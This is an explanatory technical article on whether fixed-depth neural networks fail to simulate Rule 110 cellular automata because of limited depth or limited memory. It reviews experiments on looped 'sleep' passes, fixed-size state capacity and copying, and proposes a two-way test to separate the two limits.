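# Simulating a cellular automaton for many steps in a fixed-depth neural network: limits of depth and limits of memory

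## Cellular automata, network depth and memory

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells, each holding one of a few values, in which all cells update simultaneously by the same local rule. Anyone with enough time can compute the state of a row after t updates by applying the rule t times. A neural network with a fixed number of layers may not be able to work through the updates one by one if it must output the final row in a single pass. It has to fit all t updates into the layers it has, which may limit how large t can be.

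Cellular automata suit this question because they separate how much a network must remember from how many operations it must perform in sequence, two demands that most tasks combine. In *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026) used an automaton this way and found that accuracy dropped as the number of steps t grew, even though the amount to remember stayed the same. Interpreting such a result requires some definitions, for both automata and networks.

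### Rows, rules and rollouts

*Communications in cellular automata* (Goles, Meunier and colleagues, 2009) defines a one-dimensional automaton by a finite set of states, a radius r, and a local rule f that takes 2r + 1 states and returns one. A cell's new state is f applied to its own state and the states of the r cells on each side. All cells update from the old row, so a change in one cell cannot reach its neighbour until the next step. Updating every cell once turns a row x into a new row F(x), where F is the automaton's global rule. The t-step map $F^t$ is F applied t times, and t is the rollout length.

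Goles and colleagues work with an infinite row of cells. Computer simulations need a finite row, and usually join its ends to form a ring. Ruivo, Balbi and colleagues (2025), in *Solving decision problems by distributed consensus with one-dimensional, binary, radius-2 cellular automata*, do this by counting positions modulo the length of the row, which makes the first cell the right-hand neighbour of the last.

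The automaton that matters most here, Rule 110, has two states, 0 and 1, and radius 1. A cell and its two neighbours can then form eight patterns, so the whole rule is a table with eight rows:

| Left | Cell | Right | New value of the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

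From top to bottom, the new values read 01101110, which is 110 written in binary. *A Full Computation-relevant Topological Dynamics Classification of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2011) describes this naming convention, which comes from Stephen Wolfram and covers all 256 rules of this kind. Under Rule 110, as Cook (2009) explains in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, a 0 becomes a 1 if the cell to its right is 1, a 1 becomes a 0 if both its neighbours are 1, and every other cell stays the same. Cook had earlier shown that, despite its simplicity, Rule 110 can emulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, from a suitable starting row.

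Here are three updates on a ring of eight cells:

```
t = 0   00000001
t = 1   00000011
t = 2   00000111
t = 3   00001101
```

In the first update, the last cell has the pattern 010, because the row wraps around and its right-hand neighbour is the first cell. It stays 1. The cell before it has 001 and becomes 1. The first cell has 100 and the rest have 000, so they all stay 0. In the third update, the seventh cell is 1 with a 1 on each side, so it becomes 0 and leaves the first gap in the run of 1s.

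We can predict the first cell without running the automaton. The pattern 001 always gives 1, so the left edge of the block moves one cell to the left per update. The edge starts seven cells from the first cell, which therefore stays 0 for six updates and becomes 1 at the seventh. Behind the edge, where gaps open and close, there is no obvious shortcut.

The cells of the starting row that can affect one cell t steps later form its dependency cone. Each update lets influence travel r cells in either direction, so the cone holds at most 2rt + 1 cells. For Rule 110, that is three cells after one step and seven after three. The cone can be smaller when a rule makes less use of its neighbours, and Goles and colleagues discuss automata for which the number of relevant cells stays bounded however large t gets. On a ring, the cone also can't exceed the total number of cells. With 24 cells and radius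 1, it covers the whole ring from t = 12 on, so a cell's state at step 32 can depend on the same 24 starting bits as its state at step 12, but it results from twenty more updates.

### What happens at once and what has to wait

Most current language models descend from the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced. The input is a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or, for an automaton, single 0s and 1s), and the network keeps a vector of numbers for each position. Each layer updates these vectors in two steps. In the first, called attention, each position computes a query, compares it with a key from every position it can attend to, and takes an average of those positions' values, weighted most heavily where the query and key match best. Then a small feed-forward network processes each position's vector separately, using the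 same parameters at every position.

A forward pass is one trip through the whole stack of layers. Depth is the number of layers a signal goes through in sequence, counting a layer again each time the network reuses it. Width is the size of a layer's vectors and the number of its hidden units. The encoder of the original transformer had six layers and vectors of 512 numbers. Alibaba's Qwen team lists 32 layers for its open model Qwen3.5-4B, and a single pass goes through the same 32 whether the question is easy or hard.

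Within a layer, each new vector depends only on vectors from the layer below, so a graphics processor can compute thousands of them at once. The layers themselves must be computed in order, since the second layer computes its queries, keys and values from the first layer's output. Vaswani and colleagues counted this parallelism within a layer as an advantage. An attention layer connects all positions in a constant number of sequential operations, whereas a recurrent layer, which processes the tokens in order, needs a number that grows with the length of the text. The drawback is that a longer input increases the computation in each layer of a transformer but not the number of layers.

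The plainest way to run an automaton on such a network is one update per layer. Put one cell at each position. Attention fetches the two neighbours, the feed-forward part applies the eight-row table, and a stack of t layers outputs the row t steps later. (This assumes that positions can attend in both directions, as in the original encoder. In models that generate text a position can attend only backwards, and the same work has to happen at later positions.)

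A network with fewer than t layers has to compute several steps per layer. Two updates of a radius-1 rule are equivalent to one update of a radius-2 rule, whose table has 32 rows, and k updates together need a table of $2^{2k+1}$ rows. A four-layer network that simulates 32 updates has to compute eight per layer, which takes a table of 131,072 rows. A larger network can therefore use fewer layers, but with this method its size grows exponentially with the number of updates per layer.

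The alternative is a shortcut, a method that computes the result of t steps in far fewer than t sequential operations. The moving left edge gave one, but only for one cell and one starting row. Lee and colleagues note that nobody knows an efficient parallel shortcut for Rule 110 in general, and complexity theory gives some reason to doubt that one exists.

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) object in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that research on larger models usually treats width and depth as interchangeable. In their Sudoku comparison, many easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones, whose blanks can be filled in independently. They place cellular automata, with Rule 110 as the example, among the problems where only more sequential computation helps. They concede that this claim is about the worst case. Most rows that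 come up in practice might be easier, and an approximate answer might take little computation.

### A memory that grows and a memory that does not

Attention gives the model direct access to the starting row as long as that row is in the text the model can attend to. For this, every attention layer stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the attention cache. *Priming* (2026) describes this cache as an eidetic memory because it retains every token exactly, but it grows with every token.

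State-space models and linear attention keep a fixed-size state instead. In a simple version, which Lee and colleagues write out, the state is a matrix S, and token number i changes it as follows:

$$S_i = \alpha_i S_{i-1} + \beta_i v_i k_i^{\top}$$

For each new token, the layer multiplies the old matrix S by a factor α between 0 and 1, then adds the outer product of the token's value and key, scaled by β. To read from the memory, the layer multiplies S by a query. The matrix stays the same size, so all the tokens share the same space and older ones fade. Its entries behave like weights that change as the model reads its input, so this kind of state is also called fast weights.

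In terms of depth, this update is parallel, even though each $S_i$ builds on the one before. Expanding the formula gives $S_i$ as a sum with one term per earlier token. Every factor in the sum comes from the layer's input and none from S itself, so the terms can be computed at the same time. Liu and colleagues therefore class state-space models with transformers, as models that process all the available input in parallel, even though people call them sequence models.

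Many current models combine both memories. Shin (2026), in *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs*, calculates their sizes for Qwen3.5-4B, in which 8 of the 32 layers use attention and 24 use a fixed-size state. The cache stores 16,384 numbers per token, while the state stores about 12.6 million in total, regardless of the text's length. The two are equal at 768 tokens, and at 100,000 tokens the cache is about 130 times as large as the state. The newer Qwen3.8 also mixes the two, and *PrefixChain* (2026) explains that such models keep some attention because a fixed-size state can limit accurate recall of details from earlier in the text.

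Memory capacity is the number of bits that a model's stored state can hold, and memory load is the number of bits that a task requires it to keep. A row of L cells in an automaton takes L bits, and the starting row determines every later row, so the load is at most L bits whether t is 0 or 1,000. Later rows can carry less information, because different starting rows can lead to the same later row. Under Rule 110, for example, a ring of all 0s and a ring of all 1s both become all 0s. If the question is about a single cell at a step known in advance, a model that computes the answer before storing anything needs to keep only one bit.

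### Two ways to get the wrong answer

When a network outputs the wrong value for a cell at step t, an observer can't tell the cause from that value alone. The network may have lost the starting row, because its state was too small or because later text displaced the row, or it may still have the row but be unable to perform enough sequential operations to advance it t steps.

Limits of depth can be separated from limits of memory by changing one quantity at a time. At t = 0 the network only has to recall the row, so using longer rows, or more of them, increases the memory load without adding updates. Increasing t while keeping the number and length of rows fixed adds updates without changing the memory load. If a network recalls the row perfectly at t = 0 but fails at t = 32, the failure was not caused by a lack of room to store the row. A larger state should help if the network fails to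 retain the row, while more layers, or repeated passes through the same layers, should help if it cannot perform enough updates.

Shin measured a memory failure at a constant depth of 32 layers. Rounding the state of Qwen3.5-4B from 16 bits per number to 8 cut its accuracy on 200 school mathematics problems from 60.0% to 34.5%. When Shin saved each rounding error and added it back at the next token, accuracy returned to 60.0%.

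A network may have room to store the starting row but not enough working space for the intermediate ones. In *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, Burtsev (2024) trained a transformer that predicted the next row well but rows further ahead badly. Burtsev considered two explanations: the hidden vectors could not store more than one row, or the task required more sequential applications of the rule than the layers could perform. Working space depends on the network's width, and in principle it need not grow with the number of steps t, since each new row can replace the last.

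### What a network can express and what training finds

Depth and memory limit what a network could do with the best possible weights, but training may never find those weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes this distinction for the theorems that establish transformers as universal approximators. These theorems guarantee that some setting of the weights comes close to the desired function, but not that gradient descent, the usual training method, will find it.

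The gap shows up in experiments. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared the predictions of seven theories with the performance of small trained transformers and of large language models. Predictions that a task is hard held up much better than predictions that a task is easy, perhaps because "easy" often means that somebody has constructed suitable weights by hand. A correct prediction that a task is hard can still be right for the wrong reason. Several of the theories rule out parity (whether a string has an odd number of 1s), and the transformers did fail at it. But they failed to fit even their training data, which Altabaa and colleagues take as a sign of trouble in training rather than a limit on what the network can express.

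Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, showed networks eight frames of an automaton on an 8 × 8 grid, with a rule not used in training, and asked for the next eight. A convolutional network, whose layers combine neighbouring cells, had access to all the evidence. It got 96.3% of the cells right but completed 18.9% of the rollouts without an error. The network produced its frames one at a time, with a single update per pass, so having too few layers for a long rollout cannot explain its errors.

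Those two percentages come from the same predictions. The choice between them matters in this field because exact-match accuracy counts an answer as correct only if every bit is right, so even a low error rate per cell can reduce it sharply. Guo and Liu calculate that at 99.9% accuracy per cell, with independent errors, about two in five of their 512-cell rollouts would still contain a mistake.

A failed training run is therefore weaker evidence about depth than a successful one. A network that learns to simulate t steps shows that it can express them, but a failure may be due to the training. Lee and colleagues count a network as failing if it does not learn the task within a fixed number of training tokens. They do not claim that the same architecture could never learn it with unlimited data, computing power and time.

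## Rule 110 predicted after the input has been erased

In the main experiment of Lee and colleagues, a small language model reads the starting rows of four runs of Rule 110 and loses access to them before it has to answer. Each row is a string of 24 bits, and the four strings are unrelated. After every 24 tokens, the training program clears the attention cache. At the end, the model must output four bits: the first cell of each row after t updates. With a bar for each erasure, a training sequence looks like this:

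```
row 1 (24 bits) | row 2 (24 bits) | row 3 (24 bits) | row 4 (24 bits) | 4 answers
```

By the time the model answers, attention cannot reach any of the 96 input bits. A transformer with no other memory can only guess, even at t = 0, where the right answer is the first bit of each string. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, in the version listed by the machine-learning conference ICML) includes the regular transformer among the models that fail. On this task it fails only because it lacks memory, so more layers would not help.

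The model Lee and colleagues study most closely is a hybrid with four layers and vectors of 256 numbers. The first and third layers use attention, and the second and fourth have a fixed-size state that survives the erasures. While a string is still in the cache, attention can combine its bits, and the layer above can write the result into its state. The model then has to produce each answer in one forward pass, without written steps, because the researchers want it to do the slow work in advance and answer at normal speed.

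The value of t is fixed within each training run, and the question is always about the first cell. A model trained for t = 32 can therefore specialise in 32 updates and start computing them as soon as it has a string.

### How much the model has to remember

How much the model has to store depends on when it does the updates. If it runs all t updates before the erasure, as Lee and colleagues suggest, it needs to store only the first cell of each of the four final rows, which takes four bits. If it leaves some or all of the updates until it answers, it has to store four whole rows, which take at most 96 bits for any t.

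A model that postpones the updates can leave out any cell that has no effect on the answer, and at small t there are many such cells. On a ring of 24 cells, the dependency cone of the first cell contains one cell at t = 0, nine at t = 4, 17 at t = 8 and all 24 from t = 12 on. Such a model would have to store 4, 36, 68 and 96 bits respectively, so its memory load grows with t until t = 12 and is constant after that.

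Even 96 bits are very little for this kind of memory. The two state layers are of a type called Gated DeltaNet, which Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, introduced. Token number i changes the state as follows:

$$S_i = \alpha_i S_{i-1}\left(I - \beta_i k_i k_i^{\top}\right) + \beta_i v_i k_i^{\top}$$

The bracket removes part of whatever the layer had stored under the key k before the layer writes the new value v. The simpler update only fades the old contents and adds the new. With β = 1 and a key of length 1, reading the memory with k immediately after the write returns exactly v. The layer can therefore overwrite one item without changing items stored under unrelated (orthogonal) keys, apart from the fading by α.

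Each layer has several such matrices, one per head. A head is a parallel copy of the memory that works with part of the layer's vector. Lee and colleagues do not give their number of heads, so we can only estimate the size of their state. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) describes a publicly available Gated DeltaNet layer of width 128 with four heads, each with a 64 × 32 matrix, for a total of 8,192 numbers. At width 256, the same proportions give four 128 × 64 matrices, or 32,768 numbers per layer and 65,536 across the two layers.

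If each of those numbers held only one usable bit, the state could still hold almost 700 times the 96 bits. Using more heads would make the state smaller, since each head's matrix would have fewer rows and columns, but even 32 heads would leave 8,192 numbers, enough for more than 80 times the 96 bits.

Counting the numbers in the state may overstate how much the memory can retrieve. Yang and colleagues point out that the dimension of such a matrix limits how many key-value pairs it can keep fully separate. In the estimate above, a key has 64 entries, so one matrix can separate 64 pairs, too few to store each of the 96 bits under its own key. But the model has eight matrices, and it doesn't have to store the bits one by one. Attention can gather a whole string into the vector of its last token, and the next layer can write that vector into the state under a single key, so four keys are enough.

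The claim that memory was not the limit therefore rests on arithmetic. The arithmetic is good and leaves a wide margin, but Lee and colleagues did not test the claim by changing the size of the state. Every Rule 110 model in the paper has the same width and the same two state layers, and the appendix contains only repeated runs of a different task. The t = 0 case does not test whether the model can retain whole strings either, because the first bits alone are enough to answer it. Asking the model to repeat all 96 bits after the last erasure would have tested this directly.

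### Accuracy at 32 steps

Lee and colleagues report that without extra passes, accuracy "drops rapidly" as t increases. The runs with 4 and 8 updates converged so early that the team stopped them before the others. At t = 32 the model reached only about 10% exact-match accuracy after nearly five billion training tokens.

Lee and colleagues call the 10% accuracy close to random guessing. Guessing four bits by fair coin flips gets all four right 6.25% of the time, so 10% looks slightly better than chance.

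A score of about 10% probably doesn't show that a network has learned to apply Rule 110, because it could reach that score by learning only that 1s are more common than 0s. If all eight patterns of a cell and its neighbours are equally likely, five of them give a 1. Over longer runs the automaton tends to settle into a repeating background, 00010011011111, in which eight of the 14 cells, or 57%, are 1s. If 57% of the correct answers are 1, a model that always outputs 1 gets all four right in $0.57^4$ of cases, or about 10.6%. The share of 1s on a row of 24 cells may differ, since 24 is not a multiple of 14. At 55% the score would be 9.2%, and at 60% it would be 13.0%.

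The network saw plenty of examples. At 100 tokens per sequence, five billion tokens make 50 million sequences, which contain 200 million strings. There are only 16.8 million different 24-bit strings, so if the strings were random, each would have appeared about twelve times. The network could hardly have memorised the answers, because a four-layer network of this width has roughly three million parameters, too few to store 16.8 million unrelated answers.

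Limited depth is a natural explanation for the drop, since each of the four layers would have to compute eight updates. Lee and colleagues give this explanation and cite the proof that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, which is the formal reason to doubt that a general shortcut exists.

Up to t = 12, the number of possible input patterns grows along with the number of updates. At t = 4 the answer depends on nine cells, which can form 512 patterns. At t = 8 there are 131,072 patterns, and from t = 12 on there are 16.8 million. A network that learned no updates and only memorised which patterns lead to a 1 would also do well at 4 steps, worse at 8 and very badly at 12, so the growth in patterns could explain part of the early drop in accuracy. From t = 12 to t = 32 only the number of updates increases, so accuracy in that range is better evidence about depth.

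### Several passes before each erasure

If a lack of depth is the problem, more depth should help, and Lee and colleagues add it without adding parameters. Just before each erasure, the model goes through its four layers several times while the string is still in the cache. They call this phase sleep, after the theory that animals move memories into long-term storage by replaying them during sleep. Training works as follows:

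1. The program sets the state S to zero and splits the sequence into chunks of at most 24 tokens.
2. For a chunk that contains a string, it turns the tokens into vectors h and runs h and S through the four layers N times. Each pass starts from the h and S that the previous pass produced.
3. It discards h and the attention cache, and keeps S.
4. For the chunk with the answers, it runs the layers once and measures the error on the four bits.
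5. It sends the error signal back through all of these passes and adjusts the weights.

With N = 1 this is the ordinary hybrid. "Four loops" in the paper means four passes in total (N = 4), so a string goes through 16 layers in sequence. Since the program discards h, the extra passes can affect the answers only through S. The size of S and the number of parameters do not depend on N, so looping is a better test than stacking 16 different layers, which would have added six more state layers and a larger memory.

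At t = 32, two passes raised exact-match accuracy from about 10% to about 20%, and three or four passes raised it above 30%, averaged over seven random seeds. All runs used the same data in the same order. Lee and colleagues tuned the learning rate on the model without loops, which favoured that baseline. The table lists these results alongside the work each layer would have to do. Its last column converts the scores to accuracy per bit, assuming that errors on the four bits are independent.

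| Passes | Layers in sequence | Updates per layer for t = 32 | Rows in the combined rule table | All four bits right | Implied accuracy per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 131,072 | about 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 512 | about 20% | 67% |
| 3 | 12 | up to 3 | 128 | above 30% | above 74% |
| 4 | 16 | 2 | 32 | above 30% | above 74% |

The improvement is real, but the models are still far from solving the task. The best ones get roughly 75% of single bits right, compared with about 57% for always answering 1. A model would score about the same as the best ones if it worked out the right bit for 40% of strings and answered 1 for the rest.

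Sixteen layers are too few for 32 steps at one update per layer, but they should be enough at two, because the combined table for two updates has only 32 rows, which is small for a network of this width. A run with the same ratio, four layers for 8 steps, converged early. If only the number of updates per layer mattered, four passes should have made 32 steps much easier than they did.

Training may account for the rest. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that sending the error signal through many repeated passes can make training slow and unstable. Like the baseline, the looped models may have needed more than their fixed budget of training tokens. The eight-step task was also easier because its answers depend on fewer cells.

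The count of 16 layers strictly applies only to the last string. The state carries over from chunk to chunk, so while the model processes the second string, it can also read what it stored about the first, process it further and write it back. With four passes per chunk, the first string could in principle go through many more than 16 layers by the end. With one pass per chunk, carrying the state over adds no depth, because the top layer's output vectors never return to the bottom. Measuring accuracy separately for each of the four strings would show whether the looped models use the extra depth.

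### What another pass adds besides depth

Looping keeps the parameters and the size of the state constant, but it changes more than depth. Attention in these models runs only backwards, so during the first pass a cell's position has no access to the cell on its right, which Rule 110 needs for the update. Only the last position has access to the whole string. By the second pass, the state already contains information about all 24 cells, and every position can read it. Some of the improvement from one pass to two may therefore come from rereading the string with its right-hand side available.

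Each pass also writes to the state again, so a model can use the second pass to correct or sharpen what it stored in the first. This would make the memory easier to read even without further updates of the automaton. A looped model also uses more computation for the same number of tokens. Lee and colleagues measured that training speed falls roughly in proportion to N, so four passes take about four times as long as one. They compare models at equal tokens, but with equal computation the baseline could have trained on about four times as many.

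Testing an unlooped network of the same effective depth, with one layer for each layer pass in the looped network, would help to distinguish these explanations. *CHASE* (2026) makes such a comparison for Mamba, a family of state-space models, on two small reasoning tasks, one involving modular arithmetic and the other following a chain of earlier occurrences in a text. The looped models beat unlooped models with the same number of parameters on both tasks. In several settings they also matched or exceeded unlooped models of equal effective depth, which have more parameters. Separate weights for each layer brought no advantage in those settings, which fits the idea that the gains come mostly from depth, at least on tasks of this kind. In general language modelling, deeper unlooped models still predicted text better for the same amount of computation.

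In the Rule 110 experiment, Lee and colleagues varied t with a single pass and varied the number of passes at t = 32, but they did not vary both together. If depth is the limit, more passes should let a model learn longer rollouts but help little on short ones. Their results on Depo, a task about following links from node to node, roughly fit this pattern.

### Word problems with more or fewer operations

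Lee and colleagues also tried the method on language models that other groups had already trained. They used GSM-Infinite, which generates school mathematics problems with an adjustable number of arithmetic operations and can pad them with misleading filler. Their problems took one to eight operations to solve and were 2,000 to 3,300 tokens long. The program cleared the cache every 2,000 tokens, so the model could no longer attend to most of a problem when it had to answer. The question came first, so the model could store relevant information as it read. Again it had to answer in one pass, without writing out any steps.

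One of the two models, Jet-Nemotron 2B, is a hybrid that already has a fixed-size state. Lee and colleagues repeated the middle 14 of its 28 layers up to six times. The other, Ouro 1.4B, came out of its original training as a looped model, but with attention only, so they inserted six layers with a fixed-size state and repeated the whole stack up to four times. On the harder problems, accuracy improved as follows:

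| Model | Operations | One pass | Most passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet-Nemotron 2B (six passes) | 6 | 0.742 | 0.812 |
| Jet-Nemotron 2B (six passes) | 8 | 0.351 | 0.388 |
| Ouro 1.4B (four passes) | 6 | 0.419 | 0.615 |
| Ouro 1.4B (four passes) | 8 | 0.210 | 0.272 |

On problems with two or four operations, accuracy was often near its ceiling regardless of the number of passes, especially for Jet-Nemotron. Lee and colleagues conclude that extra passes help most where a problem needs more reasoning. The gain is indeed larger with six operations than with two, but from six to eight it shrinks from 0.196 to 0.062 for Ouro and from 0.070 to 0.037 for Jet-Nemotron. Problems with eight operations may be too hard even with the extra passes.

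Ouro gained more than Jet-Nemotron, which Lee and colleagues think may be due to Ouro's earlier training with loops. They also note that Jet-Nemotron has the larger state. This is the paper's closest comparison of memories of different sizes, but the two models differ in too many other ways to conclude anything about memory from it.

For Ouro they repeated the training with three random seeds. The appendix gives the average accuracy after 815 training steps, with standard errors:

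| Passes | 2 operations | 4 operations | 6 operations | 8 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.678 ± 0.149 | 0.768 ± 0.101 | 0.281 ± 0.074 | 0.124 ± 0.026 |
| 2 | 0.841 ± 0.006 | 0.886 ± 0.003 | 0.414 ± 0.007 | 0.168 ± 0.007 |
| 4 | 0.842 ± 0.003 | 0.923 ± 0.006 | 0.530 ± 0.008 | 0.230 ± 0.003 |

Lee and colleagues describe the variation between runs as small, which is true of the looped models but not of the model with one pass. Its results on the easiest problems vary so much that the advantage of looping there could be luck. On problems with six and eight operations, the advantage is three to four times the standard error. The second and third rows are better evidence for depth. Going from two passes to four made no difference on problems with two operations, a small difference with four, and a clear difference with six and eight, as one would expect if harder problems need more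 sequential steps.

GSM-Infinite still does not separate depth from memory as cleanly as Rule 110 does. The filler keeps the text length in the same range, but a problem with eight operations usually has more quantities to track than a problem with two, so the memory load probably rises with the number of steps.

A further experiment shows that extra passes can help where little reasoning is involved. Lee and colleagues let Ouro keep a sliding window of roughly the last 512 tokens, so that older tokens dropped out gradually instead of the whole cache being cleared at once. The problems were now four to six times as long as the window. Even on problems with two operations, where the main difficulty is finding and keeping the relevant facts among the filler, the model got only 59.6% right with one pass. Looping raised this to 90.5%.

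Lee and colleagues take this to mean that longer sleep also helps the model compress and retrieve what it has read. If so, an improvement from looping cannot by itself prove that a model lacked depth, because the extra passes may have helped it store the information better. The argument for a depth limit on Rule 110 therefore depends more on the drop in accuracy as t increases, and on the small memory load, than on the improvement from looping.

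Extra passes can help a model that never loses its input. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, applied the method to transformers that use only attention and keep their whole cache. After each window of text, the model makes additional passes over it to refine the stored keys and values, which then serve as context for the next window. On program code unlike its training data, a model with two passes predicted the text as well as an ordinary model with 2.10 times as much context, and a model with four passes matched one with 2.39 times as much. In the first window, before any refined context was available, the models with extra passes did worse than the ordinary one. Limited space in a fixed-size state cannot explain the later gains, because these transformers have no such state. But the additional passes let attention run in both directions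 within a window, so the gains may come partly from letting each token use the text after it, and only partly from depth.

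## Copying and recall, where memory size is the limit

In a copying task, a model reads a row of random bits, loses access to it, and then has to write it out again. This is equivalent to simulating an automaton for t = 0 steps. There are no updates to perform, so a model can't fail because it is unable to perform enough of them.

### Why a small state cannot copy a long string

Suppose the model's state has b bits when the input disappears. The state can then take at most $2^b$ different values. Everything the model writes afterwards depends on that value alone, so it can write at most $2^b$ different strings, and it copies correctly only if the input was one of them. There are $2^n$ strings of n bits. If all are equally likely, the probability of a correct copy is at most

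$$\frac{2^b}{2^n} = 2^{b-n}$$

Four rows of 24 random bits contain 96 bits. A model with 64 bits of state can reproduce them all at most once in $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) attempts. It can reach that limit by storing 64 of the bits and guessing the other 32 at random. It would then get about 83% of the individual bits right, but its exact-match accuracy would be close to zero, as it would be if the model had stored nothing.

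The bound does not depend on depth. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves it for every model with a fixed-size state, regardless of how many parameters the model has or how long each update takes. More layers can help only if they increase the size of the state. The bound assumes random strings, since ordinary text has regularities that let a model store it in fewer bits.

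A model whose state has enough bits to store a string may still fail to copy it correctly. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers could store at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, but they warn that a model may not learn to use its state this way.

### Early experiments on copying and recall

Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of letters. On strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about 100 times fewer examples than Mamba. An LSTM, an older recurrent network with a fixed-size state, did not learn the task. When the training strings had at most 50 letters, every model learned to copy them. On longer strings, the accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM fell to zero almost immediately, while the transformers' accuracy declined gradually.

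The storage bound cannot explain Mamba's difficulties here, although Lee and colleagues cite this work to support the view that memory capacity is the bottleneck. A string of 300 random letters contains about 1,400 bits. The Mamba model had 24 layers with at least 1,024 channels each and 32 numbers per channel, so its state held at least 786,000 numbers. Jelassi and colleagues also tried up to 256 numbers per channel, which should have helped if the state had been too small, but 32 worked best.

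The lookup task is better evidence about memory. The model gets a string and a short key, and has to output the letters that follow the key in the string. If the key comes after the string, the model must have stored the whole string, but if the key comes first, the model can keep just the key and wait for a match. On strings longer than those in training, models with a fixed-size state did poorly when the key came last and perfectly when it came first, although the strings were equally long.

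Mamba models trained on ordinary text showed a similar weakness. When the input contained a phone book of 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters found the right number more often than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. The largest Mamba could copy some passages of natural text, but when the researchers shuffled the words, which makes text harder to compress, its accuracy on strings of length 300 fell to zero.

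In *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) varied the size of the model's state. In their task, multi-query associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "A 4 B 3 C 6" and must then give the value for each of several keys. They trained six architectures on sequences of 256 tokens with 4 to 64 pairs, and tested them on 1,024 tokens with 4 to 256 pairs. Enlarging an architecture's state almost always improved its recall. Recall also differed between architectures with states of the same size, and among the existing designs Mamba made the best use of a small state.

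They also proved that any recurrent model needs a state whose size in bits grows at least in proportion to the length of the input. In their language models of 1.3 billion parameters, the weakness was specific to recall. A transformer scored 73.2% and Mamba 12.9% on extracting facts from documents, but on common-sense questions with short texts they scored 47.6% and 46.8%.

### How much a fixed-size state holds in practice

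The number of bits in a state is a poor guide to what a model can retrieve from it, because items stored under non-orthogonal keys interfere with one another. According to *Hybrid Associative Memories* (2026), retrieval from linear attention starts to degrade when the sequence length is on the order of the key dimension.

Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured the usable capacity of the state. A model with a state of S numbers could recall about S/32 key-value pairs, with keys and values drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. When they kept S fixed and varied the number of parameters from 0.27 to 4.4 million, recall barely changed. Copying gave a similar capacity, about S/30 tokens. Each of those tokens carried 12 bits, so each number in the state stored roughly 0.4 bits, far less than the 16 or 32 bits it occupies in memory. Beyond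 capacity, accuracy declined smoothly.

This ratio allows a stricter check on the Rule 110 experiment, where the state probably held about 65,000 numbers. If each bit of a row took as much room as one of these tokens, the state could hold about 2,200 bits, more than 20 times the 96 it needed. Even the lowest estimate of the state's size, 8,192 numbers, leaves room for about 270 bits.

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, found the same dependence on size theoretically. The state must grow linearly with the number of stored pairs and logarithmically with the vocabulary. In the multi-layer Mamba models they trained, recall depended on the number of layers multiplied by the state size per layer. Adding layers to such a model therefore adds memory as well as depth, which complicates any experiment that adds layers to test whether depth is the limit.

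Zhang (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers*, varied the number of pairs to recall and the state dimension separately. To reach 90% accuracy, a gated linear-attention model needed a median state dimension of 8 for 8 pairs, 32 for 16 pairs, and 64 for 24 pairs, over five random seeds.

Zhang's other experiment limits the network's working space. The network can reread its input on each of 16 passes, but it carries only a few vectors, called slots, from one pass to the next. It must follow up to eight independent chains of links and report where each one ends. With fewer slots than chains, average accuracy was 4.1%, while a control network that kept a vector for every position was almost perfect with two or more chains. Zhang also proves that extra passes do not make a small state large, since a conventional computer can simulate the network by storing only the slots,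 some temporary workspace and a counter for the passes. The experiment kept the number of passes fixed, so it did not test whether more would have helped. The storage bound also does not make the failure inevitable, because each chain's position takes only 4 bits and a single slot has room for several positions, as Zhang acknowledges.

### The two-way test

The two-way test changes one quantity at a time in the Rule 110 task. The experimenter first keeps t at 0 and increases the number of strings until recall fails, then fixes the number of strings well below that point and increases t. Wherever accuracy drops, the experimenter trains one model with a larger state and another with more depth.

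| Change to the Rule 110 task | If memory is the limit | If depth is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| More strings at t = 0 | Accuracy falls once the strings exceed the usable capacity | Accuracy stays high |
| Four strings, larger t | Accuracy is already low at t = 0, and larger t adds no memory load | Accuracy is high at t = 0 and falls as t grows |
| Larger state, same depth | Accuracy recovers | Little changes |
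| More passes, same state | Little changes | The model manages larger t |

The table should hold only if the model has to output whole rows, which keeps the memory load from growing with t. Lee and colleagues asked for only the first cell. They tested larger t and more passes, but not more strings or a larger state.

The capacity measurements suggest that a state of 65,000 numbers should hold between 90 and 1,100 strings before recall breaks down, depending on whether a bit takes up as much room as a 12-bit token or a twelfth of it. Shrinking the state would take less compute than adding strings to reach that limit. With a few hundred to 3,000 numbers, four strings should already be close to the limit.

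To enlarge the state, it is better to change only its dimensions, as Lindqvist and Orvieto did, because widening the whole network also adds parameters and working space. Extra depth should come from repeated passes, which leave the size of the state unchanged. Since passes can also help a model store its input, the experimenter should test them at t = 0 too, close to the memory limit. If they raise accuracy there, part of any gain at t = 32 may come from better storage.

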